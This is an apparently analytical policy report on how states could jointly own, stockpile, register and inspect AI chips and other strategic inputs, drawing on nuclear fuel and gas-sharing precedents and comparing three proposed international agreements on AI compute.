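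Other groups of states would find the legal basis hardest to copy. The proposal rests on two articles of the EU's founding treaties, one on the internal market and one on industrial competitiveness. As an EU regulation, it would apply directly to companies in every member state, without national laws like New Zealand's. A government that voted against activating the crisis stage would still be bound by the result, and companies could challenge their fines before the EU's Court of Justice. The member states transferred these powers to the EU long before AI chips became a concern. As in the Coal and Steel Community, ministers would decide whether there is a crisis, and a common executive would then give orders to firms.

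A group such as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands has no such treaty and no common court. Each government could promise to give priority to the others' urgent orders, but it would need powers under its own law to keep the promise, and its own courts would hear complaints from companies whose contracts it had overridden. The Netherlands' promise would also have to comply with EU law. The closest precedent for such a group is the council of 1918, in which ministers agreed on shares and then each gave the necessary orders in their own country.

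## Owning a stock, a plant or a field in common

The oil treaty and the EU's planned crisis powers both redirect goods that companies already own. States can also buy or build something together before a shortage begins. Whatever they own is still on some state's territory, under the authority of that state's police, regulators and courts. The owners therefore need an agreement with the host state about who may enter, what may leave and who can stop the work.

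Three such arrangements, two in nuclear fuel and one in natural gas, have lasted for years:

| | Uranium fuel bank | Urenco | Malaysia–Thailand gas area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | British and Dutch governments, a third each; two German utilities, the last third | Both states, with equal rights to the gas; contractors keep part of the output |
| Who decides | IAEA's Director General, under conditions fixed in advance | Company on business; three governments, unanimously, on technology and sites | Two co-chairmen jointly; both governments approve contracts and budgets |
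| Who inspects | IAEA and Kazakh authorities | IAEA, Euratom (the EU's nuclear inspectorate) and national regulators | A joint authority, whose own records either government can demand |

### A fuel bank in Kazakhstan

Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium. An enrichment plant makes it by raising the share of the isotope that splits easily from under 1% to as much as 5%, and the same plant could enrich the uranium further to make material for bombs. Governments that worry about the spread of nuclear weapons would therefore prefer other countries to buy their fuel abroad, but a country that does so could lose its supply in a political dispute. The IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, set up a fuel bank to reduce that risk.

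The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, in the chemical form that fuel makers use, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA estimates that this could power a large city for three years. The bank opened in October 2019. Donors had pledged $150 million, which the IAEA expected to cover set-up and running costs until 2036. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, gave $50 million of this. Most of the rest came from the United States, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway, while Kazakhstan mainly contributed the site.

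A member state can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply to one of its power plants and it cannot get fuel on the market or in any other way. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which opens all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection, and the agency's board must not be examining any safeguards problem in that country. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the agency can restock. The Director General judges whether a request meets these conditions. Other governments do not vote on each sale, but they have some influence because the board can make a country ineligible by taking up a safeguards case against it.

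No sale from the bank is publicly known. This could mean that the bank is deterring embargoes, because a supplier gains less from cutting off a customer who can get fuel elsewhere, or that nobody needed the bank.

States can still affect access to the fuel, even though the IAEA owns it. When the agency and Kazakhstan signed their agreement in August 2015, NS Energy reported that Kazakh law would govern the bank and the agency would manage it. Kazakhstan is also landlocked, so the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with China and Russia. A customer in a dispute with one of them would depend on the route through the other. Still, buyers do not have to rely on a supplier government to release the fuel, as they would with the reserves that Russia and the United States each hold.

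### How Urenco keeps its technology secret

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, so that the heavier atoms move outwards. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were each developing centrifuges when they signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. The treaty entitles each government, or a company it nominates, to an equal share in their joint enterprise, now called Urenco (British Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971). Two utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the German share in equal parts, according to Urenco's *Annual Report 2022*. The German government therefore owns no part of Urenco, but it has an equal say with the other two governments in supervising it.

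The governments supervise Urenco through a Joint Committee, in which each has one vote and all decisions must be unanimous. The committee must approve the sites of major plants and any transfer of centrifuge equipment or information out of the three countries, and it can give the company binding directives. The governments also promised not to support commercial centrifuge enrichment outside the joint enterprise, unless Urenco had first turned down the research behind it. Without that promise, one of them could have learned from its partners and then set up a competitor. After the first ten years, any government could leave on a year's notice, but the rules on secrecy and peaceful use would stay in force until the governments agreed on replacements.

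Unanimity protects the technology as long as it stays in the three countries. A plant in a fourth country needs further rules, because the host's staff will work next to the machines. In 2005 the French company Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an ageing plant that used another process. Urenco had moved its centrifuge development and manufacturing into a separate firm, Enrichment Technology Company, and Areva took half of it. The four governments' agreement on this, the Treaty of Cardiff, requires them to ensure that owning shares does not give shareholders access to classified information (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2007). Areva could therefore buy as many finished centrifuges as it needed and run them without learning how to make them, which people in the industry call a "black box" arrangement. France also agreed to permanent IAEA safeguards on any plant that used the technology,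 although as a state with nuclear weapons it has no general duty to open its plants to the IAEA.

Urenco also has a plant in New Mexico, under a 1992 agreement with the United States. The United States and four European governments later signed another agreement for any further plants there, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (2012) published that agreement's detailed rules on secrets. Anyone who handles classified centrifuge information needs clearance from their own country and approval from either the US regulator or a joint agency of the European governments. The United States may pass the technology only to other parties to the agreement, and each side must tell the other without delay if secrets leak.

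The host keeps its ordinary powers over the plant. Urenco needed permission from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to raise the enrichment limit at its New Mexico plant to just under 10%, and the NRC granted it in its *Safety Evaluation Report*. A common owner can withhold a plant's design from the host but still needs the host's licence to run the plant.

Urenco's worst leak came from inside a member state. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs that became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme and later of a smuggling network. Bannink, of the Dutch nuclear documentation centre Laka, discusses the network at length in a critical history of Urenco. Rules for foreign hosts would not have stopped Khan, because he already had access to the designs through his work.

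### Sharing gas without agreeing on a border

Malaysia and Thailand claim the same part of the seabed in the Gulf of Thailand. In 1979 they agreed to develop its oil and gas together for 50 years and to put off settling the border. The area covers about 7,250 square kilometres, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency.

A 1990 agreement, which the Centre for International Law in Singapore reproduces, sets up a Joint Authority to control exploration and production. Each government appoints a co-chairman and six other members, and decisions need the consent of both co-chairmen. Both governments must also approve the annual budget and contracts with gas companies. The Authority therefore cannot bind either state against its will, and neither has transferred sovereignty to it.

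The agreement also fixes how the Authority and its contractors divide the proceeds. For every $100 of gas sold, the contractor pays a royalty of $10 and keeps $50 to recover its costs. The remaining $40 counts as profit, which the Authority and the contractor split equally. The Authority receives $30 in total, or $15 for each government, before the Authority's own expenses and apart from taxes. The Authority may change the cost and profit portions in new contracts if both governments approve. Because these payments depend on the costs and sales the contractor reports, the Authority can audit the contractor's books and inventory its equipment.

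Police and courts still need to know whose law applies on a gas platform, so the Thai statute implementing the agreement (available from the Asia Pacific Energy Portal) defines a line dividing jurisdiction. The two governments had agreed in 1979 that such a line would not count as the border, which let each enforce its law in part of the area without giving up its claim to the rest.

The first gas arrived only in 2005, more than 25 years after the original deal, but the arrangement has lasted. OE Digital's *PTTEP, Petronas Ink 35-Year Malaysia-Thailand Gas Deals* reports that a new contract for one block started in January 2026, with the gas split equally between the two countries. The contract runs long past the original 50 years, which suggests that both governments expect to continue sharing the gas.

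It helped that neither country was already producing gas in the disputed area. Each gave up a claim to the whole field in return for a half share it could actually use. Political relations also mattered. In May 2026 Thailand's cabinet approved ending a 2001 memorandum with Cambodia on another disputed part of the Gulf (Royal Thai Government, 2026). The memorandum had never led to joint production, and the two countries had fought along their land border in 2025. A joint zone between Japan and South Korea also fell short of its founders' hopes.

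### Belfield's allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sets out a plan for a large AI project that the United States, its allies and private companies would jointly finance. The allies might include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU states. The partners would build very large data centres and use them to train the most advanced models.

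The partners would first agree on funding and structure and promise to buy the next generation of AI chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current one. With those chips they would build a pilot data centre and train one model. If that went well, they would build larger data centres and bring in the remaining private and national projects. Chipmakers might then sell their best chips first, or even exclusively, to the partnership. In the last phase, the partners would seek agreements with adversaries, using some of the project's records to show what it was doing.

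Belfield argues that allies would bring money and inputs the United States lacks, including ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. The money matters because he expects a leading data centre in 2030 to use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power, and to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Since he wrote, private companies have kept financing ever larger data centres themselves, so governments have less reason to think that only public money can pay for one.

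The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield considers giving each partner a veto, an equal vote, or a vote weighted partly by its funding. He thinks the US government would probably reject all three because its partners could block or outvote it. He thinks it would more likely consult them and then decide for itself. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs but the United States gets first access to the aircraft's advanced capabilities.

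The partners would therefore have much weaker rights than Urenco's members. A dissatisfied ally could leave, but the chips it had helped pay for would stay in the United States. Even a shareholder may not receive the product, as Iran found with its stake in the French-led enrichment company Eurodif. Belfield replies that allies could threaten to put their machines, chips and talent into a rival project, but admits that this threat is weak because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

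Belfield ranks the allied project against purely private and purely national ones on seven criteria. He puts it first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and some depend on the allies having real influence. For example, he expects an adversary to worry less about a surprise attack because the US government would have to persuade its partners first. If the US government can decide alone, this reassurance is weaker, although the partners would probably still know that a large training run was under way.

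He also proposes two ways for partners to use the finished model. They could send requests to a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could receive a copy. He compares the copies to fuel that a central enrichment plant ships to power stations. A country with a copy and its own chips could keep using the model after a dispute with Washington, so an ally worried about being cut off would value the copy more than a share in the data centre. But a copy would also be much easier to steal or misuse, and Belfield would have inspectors monitor the licensed organisations.

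### Jointly owned data centres and chip plants

States already own some computing hardware together. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy such machines. The EU gets about half of its computing time, and a group of countries that helped pay for it share the rest in proportion to their contributions. LUMI has roughly 12,000 graphics processors, far fewer than a leading developer uses, and serves mainly researchers in countries that trust each other. Its rules for dividing computing time could apply to a larger data centre, but the countries sharing it have never had to protect a model of great military value from one another.

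For a more sensitive data centre, Urenco's committee is the better template. Each government would have a veto over the site, exports of the technology and transfers of trained models, and the host would supply land, power and ordinary regulation. Urenco's ban on outside competition would be much harder to copy. In 1970 centrifuge enrichment was not yet an established business, and the three governments could direct most of the work in their countries. Private developers have now invested billions of dollars in competing AI models. Belfield's plan to absorb the remaining projects would meet the same obstacle, although priority access to chips would give developers a reason to join.

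Secrets would be harder to protect at a jointly owned chip plant than at a centrifuge plant. Finished centrifuges need little attention from the host's staff, but a chip factory employs thousands of engineers who constantly adjust its processes. A host that trained these engineers would learn a good deal even if TSMC controlled the most sensitive recipes. At the plant it is building in Dresden, TSMC limits its partners' influence by keeping 70% of the shares. Bosch, Infineon and NXP hold 10% each. The plant will make older types of chip, so TSMC is not risking its most advanced processes there.

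The Malaysia–Thailand area suggests another difficulty, which is that a plant already earning money for its owner is harder for states to share than one not yet built. Taiwan would have little reason to accept half the revenue from a factory that TSMC now owns outright. It might accept a half share in a new plant if its partners brought cheap power, machines or customers that TSMC could not otherwise get.

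### Could computing time work like reactor fuel?

A state that fears losing access to AI chips might want a reserve of computing time, similar to the fuel bank, that it could use if a supplier cut it off. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes an international consortium that would start with a register of large computing clusters and standards for their use. A later organisation might manage access to computing power, but mainly to stop malicious or unsafe users from getting it. The fuel bank, by contrast, promises supply to members that meet its conditions.

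Broadly, those conditions could also apply to a chip reserve. The reserve would own or lease chips in a host state and release computing time to a member that had lost its normal supply and could not rent elsewhere. The member would pay the market rate and would have to be in good standing under agreed safety rules. AI has no equivalent of a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so the members would first have to agree on those rules and on who checks compliance.

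Cost is a larger problem. Low-enriched uranium can stay in its steel cylinders for many years without deteriorating, according to the IAEA, but chips go out of date. Suppose that a reserve holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, that each costs $20,000 including its share of the servers and network, and that the chips last five years. The hardware costs $2 billion, so replacing it costs an average of $400 million a year. At one kilowatt per chip and six cents per kilowatt-hour, running all of them for a year costs about $53 million more. Each year, the reserve would thus spend about three times what donors pledged to set up the fuel bank and run it until 2036. It would still have only 1% or less of the chips that Belfield expects a leading training run to need in 2030.

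The reserve could recover much of this by renting out its chips in normal times, on contracts that let it take them back in an emergency. Renting would also keep the machines and staff ready. But the reserve would compete with commercial cloud companies, whereas the IAEA has to avoid distorting the fuel market. A modest reserve would make more sense for keeping existing AI services running in hospitals or government offices than for training new models, because the needs of existing services are easier to measure, more like those of a reactor waiting for its next load of fuel.

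Computing time also leaves the user more exposed to the host. Once a shipment of uranium reaches the buyer, Kazakhstan cannot shut down the reactor that uses it. Chips in a reserve stay in the host's territory, and whoever runs the data centre can stop a job by cutting the power or the network connection. The operator may also be able to see what the user is doing, although encryption can hide much of the content.

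The reserve could reduce this risk by spreading its chips across several hosts, so that no single government could block access to all of them. Small groups of chips in different countries would be adequate for running finished models but poor for training large ones. The supplier's law could still restrict use in every location. US export rules, for example, might bar an embargoed member from using American chips. A reserve of American chips meant to protect against a US embargo would therefore need a US commitment in advance to allow their use, as the IAEA needed transit agreements from China and Russia.

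### A shared mineral stockpile

Minerals fit the fuel-bank model better. Stored gallium needs no power or renewal, and a state that has withdrawn its share from the warehouse no longer depends on the host for it. The amounts are also small. A reserve of 50 tonnes, bought at $1,000 a kilogram, would cost $50 million. Japan and South Korea already hold national stocks of critical minerals, and the European Commission announced a pilot for joint stockpiling in its RESourceEU plan of December 2025.

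A common stock would spare each member from buying enough for its own worst case, provided they did not all need it at once. A Chinese embargo on gallium could well hit them all together. The members would then need a formula for dividing the stock, and would face the same difficulties with past use and declared need as the oil treaty. The stock would also be hard to refill, because its main supplier would be the country whose embargo had emptied it, whereas the IAEA can buy uranium from enrichers in several countries. The stock would therefore have to last the three to five years that new refineries would need.

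Rare earths are harder to stockpile because factories need specific metals, alloys and magnets, and a stock of oxide is of little use to a country that cannot process it. The owners would have to store finished materials for particular users or pay to keep a processing plant open. If they paid for a plant, they would hold it in common along with the stock, and would need to agree with the host country on who could direct its output during a shortage.

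## Counting and inspecting AI chips

States that want to divide up AI chips or hold a shared stock of them need to know how many each state has. In 1918 the Allies found that their members' figures for stocks were almost always wrong, even though they were fighting on the same side. Rival states would want to check each other's figures themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, defines verification as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another.

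Koopmanschap and Barten divide this work into three tasks for a common body: tracking new chips into monitored sites, finding existing chips elsewhere, and making sure nobody misuses the monitored chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible checks and controls by readiness. Some exist as products or working prototypes, some need engineering but no new research, others have no working prototype yet, and a few are ideas that nobody knows how to build. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

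### From the factory to the data centre

The count would start at the factories because there are so few of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that TSMC makes most AI chips on one family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Under their proposal, inspectors would follow the production of processors and memory, and then packaging, testing and server assembly.

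Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years. They weighed, and sometimes x-rayed, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they did not enter the plants. Such checks would not be enough for chips, because inspectors outside a lorry cannot tell what the chips inside can do.

Inspectors would have to go inside the factory. To be sure that no processor had disappeared, they would need to know how many had failed testing, which would reveal the factory's yield. Starting the count at packaging, where each working processor is joined to its memory, would reveal less, but inspectors would then have to trust the factory about every earlier step.

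Ansari thinks that monitoring plants and controlling their equipment is possible now, but that a full system of production controls still needs engineering work. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, also finds that new production is considerably easier to track than chips already sold. This could change if someone found a way to make AI chips without today's huge factories, which the paper treats as speculative.

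Each chip would then get a number and an entry in a register. Belfield thinks a register could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Scher and colleagues want it to list the location, type, serial number and network connections of the chips in every large cluster, and to be updated at least every 90 days. Members would announce transfers 14 days ahead, and a broken chip would stay in the register until the common body had certified its destruction.

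Ansari expects such a register to need engineering but no new research. Serial numbers are one weakness, because someone could copy them onto other chips. Tiny manufacturing variations inside each chip might serve as a fingerprint instead, but researchers still have to establish how secure this is. The register would also be sensitive, because it would show which companies and armies had bought chips, how many they had and where they kept them. An oppressive government could misuse that information.

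The register records where each chip should be, and the chain of custody records who has held it. If a chip is missing, Belfield would hold the last recorded holder responsible. A distributor that sold 1,000 chips to a company that turned out not to exist would have to account for them, so it would have a reason to investigate customers before selling. This requires little more than bookkeeping and random audits of sellers, though the auditors would see who buys from whom. Analysts can also use existing customs data to identify countries through which chips may be being diverted.

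Most chips end up in data centres, whose owners would have to declare them. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power, mainly for billing. Inspectors could compare these records with the declarations. If an owner declared 5,000 H100s at a site that drew 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000, the owner would have to explain the difference.

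The same records give some indication of what the chips are doing, and so expose part of a customer's business. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But the customers in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who are. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

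Ansari also rates on-site inspection as ready for use. Inspectors would compare the chips with the register and could seal equipment. The IAEA does this at nuclear facilities, where it has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Inspection designed to catch determined deception is not yet feasible, because it would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and destructive testing of sample chips.

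On-site inspection exposes more than any of the other checks, because someone with access to the machines might be able to copy a model. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites, such as military ones, rely more on automated measurement and give foreign inspectors less access. They concede that this could weaken the agreement if members considered it unfair.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. Suppose that a state declares 100,000 chips and that 1% of them are missing. Each chip an inspector picks at random from the register has a 99% chance of being in place, so the chance that all *n* chips she checks are in place is 0.99^*n*. Her chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% if she checks 100 chips and 95% if she checks 300.

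The size of the stock makes almost no difference, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. The share that is missing makes a large difference:

| Share of declared chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

If a state declares a million chips and 0.1% of them are missing, the missing 1,000 would be enough for a serious research cluster, yet checking 300 chips at random would probably not reveal the gap. Inspectors who repeated this check every three months would have a 70% chance of finding the gap within a year. Slow detection matters because a member that expects to go undetected for longer has more to gain from cheating.

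The formula also holds only if inspectors choose at random from the whole register, which is expensive if the chips are spread over 100 sites. If they save money by visiting only ten sites, chosen at random, and all the missing chips belong to one site, they have only a 10% chance of visiting that site, however many chips they check at each. They also need a rule for chips that are absent for innocent reasons, since some will be in transit or under repair.

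The method's main weakness is that it cannot find undeclared chips. If a state owns 110,000 chips, declares 100,000 and keeps all of those in place, inspectors could check every chip on the register without finding anything wrong. Finding a chip in its rack also does not show what it was used for the day before.

### Checks from a distance

A common body could also check a chip's location without sending anyone. A server at a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, because the answer depends on a secret key stored inside it. The server then times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. If someone moved the chip from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds.

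A slow reply proves less about a chip's location than a fast one, because network congestion can delay a reply just as distance can. A chip that is switched off does not reply at all. Still, the method is cheap. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The software version needs only engineering work, while a version built to withstand physical tampering needs research. Under either version, whoever runs the servers learns where the chips are, and armies would object to this more than cloud companies would.

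More ambitious proposals would have the chip record or limit its use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak against an owner who wants to falsify them. Another proposal is a digital licence that the chip's owner must renew. In one design, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. A third proposal puts a second processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. If someone opened the case, this processor would erase its secret keys. Ansari rates tamper-resistant counters, licences and monitoring processors as needing research, with no working prototypes.

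Ansari uses an estimate that such features need 18 months to four years of development, and then another four years before enough chips have them. If work began in 2026, enough chips would have them by roughly 2032 to 2034. Ansari also thinks that at some point between about 2032 and 2036, chipmaking could become too dispersed for governments to insist on these features. Both ranges are rough, but they leave little time to spare.

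These features don't have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing so thousands of times would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore proposes the same standard as for IAEA seals, which people can't break without leaving evidence. It would be more dangerous if a state secretly weakened the design, or the chips at the factory, because this could affect an entire production run.

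If the features worked, they could reveal less than an inspector would, for example only the total amount of computing. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down another country's data centres, and few importers would give the United States that power. The designers of the guard processor suggest requiring approval from all, or a majority, of a group of governments. Nobody has yet implemented a detailed design for this.

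### Chips outside the register

The main difficulty for any register is the chips that companies sold before it existed. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million untraced. That remainder gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is not an estimate of smuggling, since most untraced chips may have legal owners.

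Estimates of smuggling are less precise. Smugglers brought an estimated 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its central estimate was 140,000. In September 2024, Belfield cited assessments that diversion was relatively small and insignificant, which looks too optimistic if the central estimate is even roughly right. Because chip sales have grown and export rules have changed since 2024, the estimate is better evidence of how much the controls leaked that year than of how many smuggled chips China has now.

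Smuggling AI chips into China violates American export law, but the chips' owners there don't have to hide them from the Chinese government. If China joined an agreement, it could order the owners to declare the chips. Otherwise, the other members would have to find them with satellites and spies.

Satellites may miss data centres below 10 megawatts because smaller sites look ordinary from above. That threshold comes from a single automatic classifier, which missed all four smaller sites in its sample. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but its large cooling equipment would look out of place there. One with 1,000 chips needs only cooling units like those at hospitals and hotels, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that an owner could deliberately hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

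If someone spread 140,000 chips evenly over 100 sites, each site would have only 1,400, too few for satellites to find reliably. Electricity records, company documents and whistleblowers might reveal some of these sites. But foreign inspectors would usually need the host government's help to see the electricity records, and that government may be hiding the chips itself.

### Three designs for an agreement

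Three proposals combine these checks in different ways:

| | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Exports of the most advanced AI chips to states that do not meet agreed safeguards | Large training runs, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and some AI research | Production of chips that can train frontier models |
| Who inspects | An international AI agency, with audits of chip suppliers | A technical body under a US–China council, alongside members' own intelligence services | Not specified in the authors' op-ed |
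| Who may punish | Exporting states, by withholding chips | Member states, with sanctions and ultimately by disrupting AI projects | Not specified; other states could resume training |

Belfield models the proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not accept IAEA safeguards. Members would set up a chip register in the first phase and add chain of custody and random audits in the second. In the third phase, they would require security features in new chips, possibly including location checks and remote licences. In the fourth, they would begin to withhold advanced chips from states that the new agency had not found compliant. As in the similar Chips for Peace proposal, access to chips is the reward for accepting the rules, and a state that lost access would soon fall behind.

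This design needs the fewest participants, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the most important steps in the supply chain. It also builds on existing export controls. Belfield acknowledges that the design would encourage smuggling and give other states a reason to develop their own chips. States such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a rule that let others decide whether they could buy chips, much as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object to its privileged group of nuclear powers.

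China might also see the agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that existing controls already deny China advanced chips, whereas his agreement would offer it a way to regain access. That offer would attract China only if it believed the exporters would keep their promise. His penalty, withholding chips, is also hard to use against the exporters. If the United States broke the rules, for example, Taiwan would have to deny chips to the country that protects it.

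The MIRI draft goes much further and would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would require approval and monitoring. The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for some leading models in 2025. Within 120 days, members would move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities or have it monitored at its existing site. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

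Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s because a cluster of that size is too slow to train a prohibited model in a reasonable time. At the speed they assume, 16 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. A set of 16 also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would own one.

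The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that other powers might later join. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and then escalate. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the proposal by one of its authors, includes the destruction of infrastructure among the possible measures. This makes the agreement considerably more threatening than Belfield's, in which the worst penalty is to lose access to new chips. A country outside the council could have its infrastructure destroyed without having had a say in the decision.

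Scher and colleagues say that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement. They also expect the 16-chip limit to be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than about 100 chips are quite difficult to find. They are unsure how well inspectors could monitor inference, which means running a finished model. In August 2025, they judged it unclear whether running the models of the time could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, so they see delay as a risk in itself.

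The newest of the three proposals would rely mainly on controlling production. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper calling for a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips would restrict some operations that are needed to train a model but not to run a finished one. They could also block unapproved models from running.

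In *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), an op-ed that Mint published in English, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that training a model at a scale well beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to convince the world throughout that time that the chips were doing something else. Some inference-only chips would have one approved model built into their circuits. Such chips already exist, but buyers have little use for them while developers keep replacing their models, so a pause would make them more attractive.

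The advantage of this design is that most of the checking would eventually take place at a few factories. Once the old chips had gone out of use, inspectors would have much less need to monitor data centres. Until then, members would still have to find the old chips and make sure that nobody trained new models on them. The MIRI draft faces the same problem from the start. The pause would also make old chips more valuable to anyone who wanted to cheat.

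Eichengreen and colleagues recognise this and call for a sufficiently comprehensive census of existing chips. They also doubt that American and Chinese leaders would have the patience to keep cooperating, and they warn that the developers of approved models could become monopolists. To deter cheating, Eichengreen and colleagues rely on each government knowing that if it cheats, the others may end their own restraint.

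Even full compliance with a pause would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Developers can often get better answers from an existing model by giving it more computing time, and inference-only chips would provide plenty of it. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the pause, which would still prevent developers from training a much larger model but might not prevent existing models from becoming more useful for dangerous work.

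### Spying and more efficient training

Governments have good reason to fear spying under all three designs, but to different degrees. The first phases of Belfield's agreement would mostly expose sales records. The hardwired pause would need strict monitoring of chip factories, so TSMC and its competitors would have the most to lose. The MIRI draft would at first give inspectors continuing physical access to chips in data centres worldwide, including those of the leading developers. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a drawback of their plan because they believe the alternative may be human extinction. A government that does not share this belief would have little reason to let foreign inspectors near its most valuable models.

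Training methods also keep improving, so developers need fewer operations to reach the same level of ability. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. They therefore propose prohibiting some research on AI algorithms and more efficient chips, a restriction they describe as controversial. Inspectors can count chips, but to enforce a research ban they would have to interview scientists and depend on whistleblowers.

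Developers are also learning to train models on chips in different places. This undermines an agreement that relies on finding large clusters, because several small ones could do the same work. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Frontier models are much larger, and it is unclear whether this kind of training can work at that scale.

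Without a successful research ban, members would have to keep lowering their limits to prevent the same models from being trained. If the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three every year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be 0.6, and inspectors would have to keep track of individual chips.

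## What the states that hold the inputs want

Inspectors can enter a chip factory or refinery only with the host government's permission, and most plans for sharing out a scarce input require the states that hold it to send some of it where they otherwise wouldn't. Those states will compare any such plan with their outside option, which is what they would get by staying out.

For a state with few competitors, keeping sole control of an input can be more attractive than sharing it. Sole control brings income, because buyers with no other supplier will pay more. It also brings bargaining power over tariffs or another country's export rules. Some holders also see it as protection. Many Taiwanese believe that other countries would help defend the island because they need its chips, an idea known as the "silicon shield". A government can also use control to build industry at home, for example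 by banning exports of raw ore so that companies have to refine it locally.

A state that holds an input might still share control in return for something it could not secure alone. Mining countries suffer when prices collapse, so they place a high value on long-term promises to buy their output. Others need a military guarantee, or capital for refineries or power plants. Some face so much pressure from a larger power that they would prefer common rules to a series of private demands.

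### The best export tax for a sole supplier

Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of 2, a seller who raises the price by 1% sells about 2% less.

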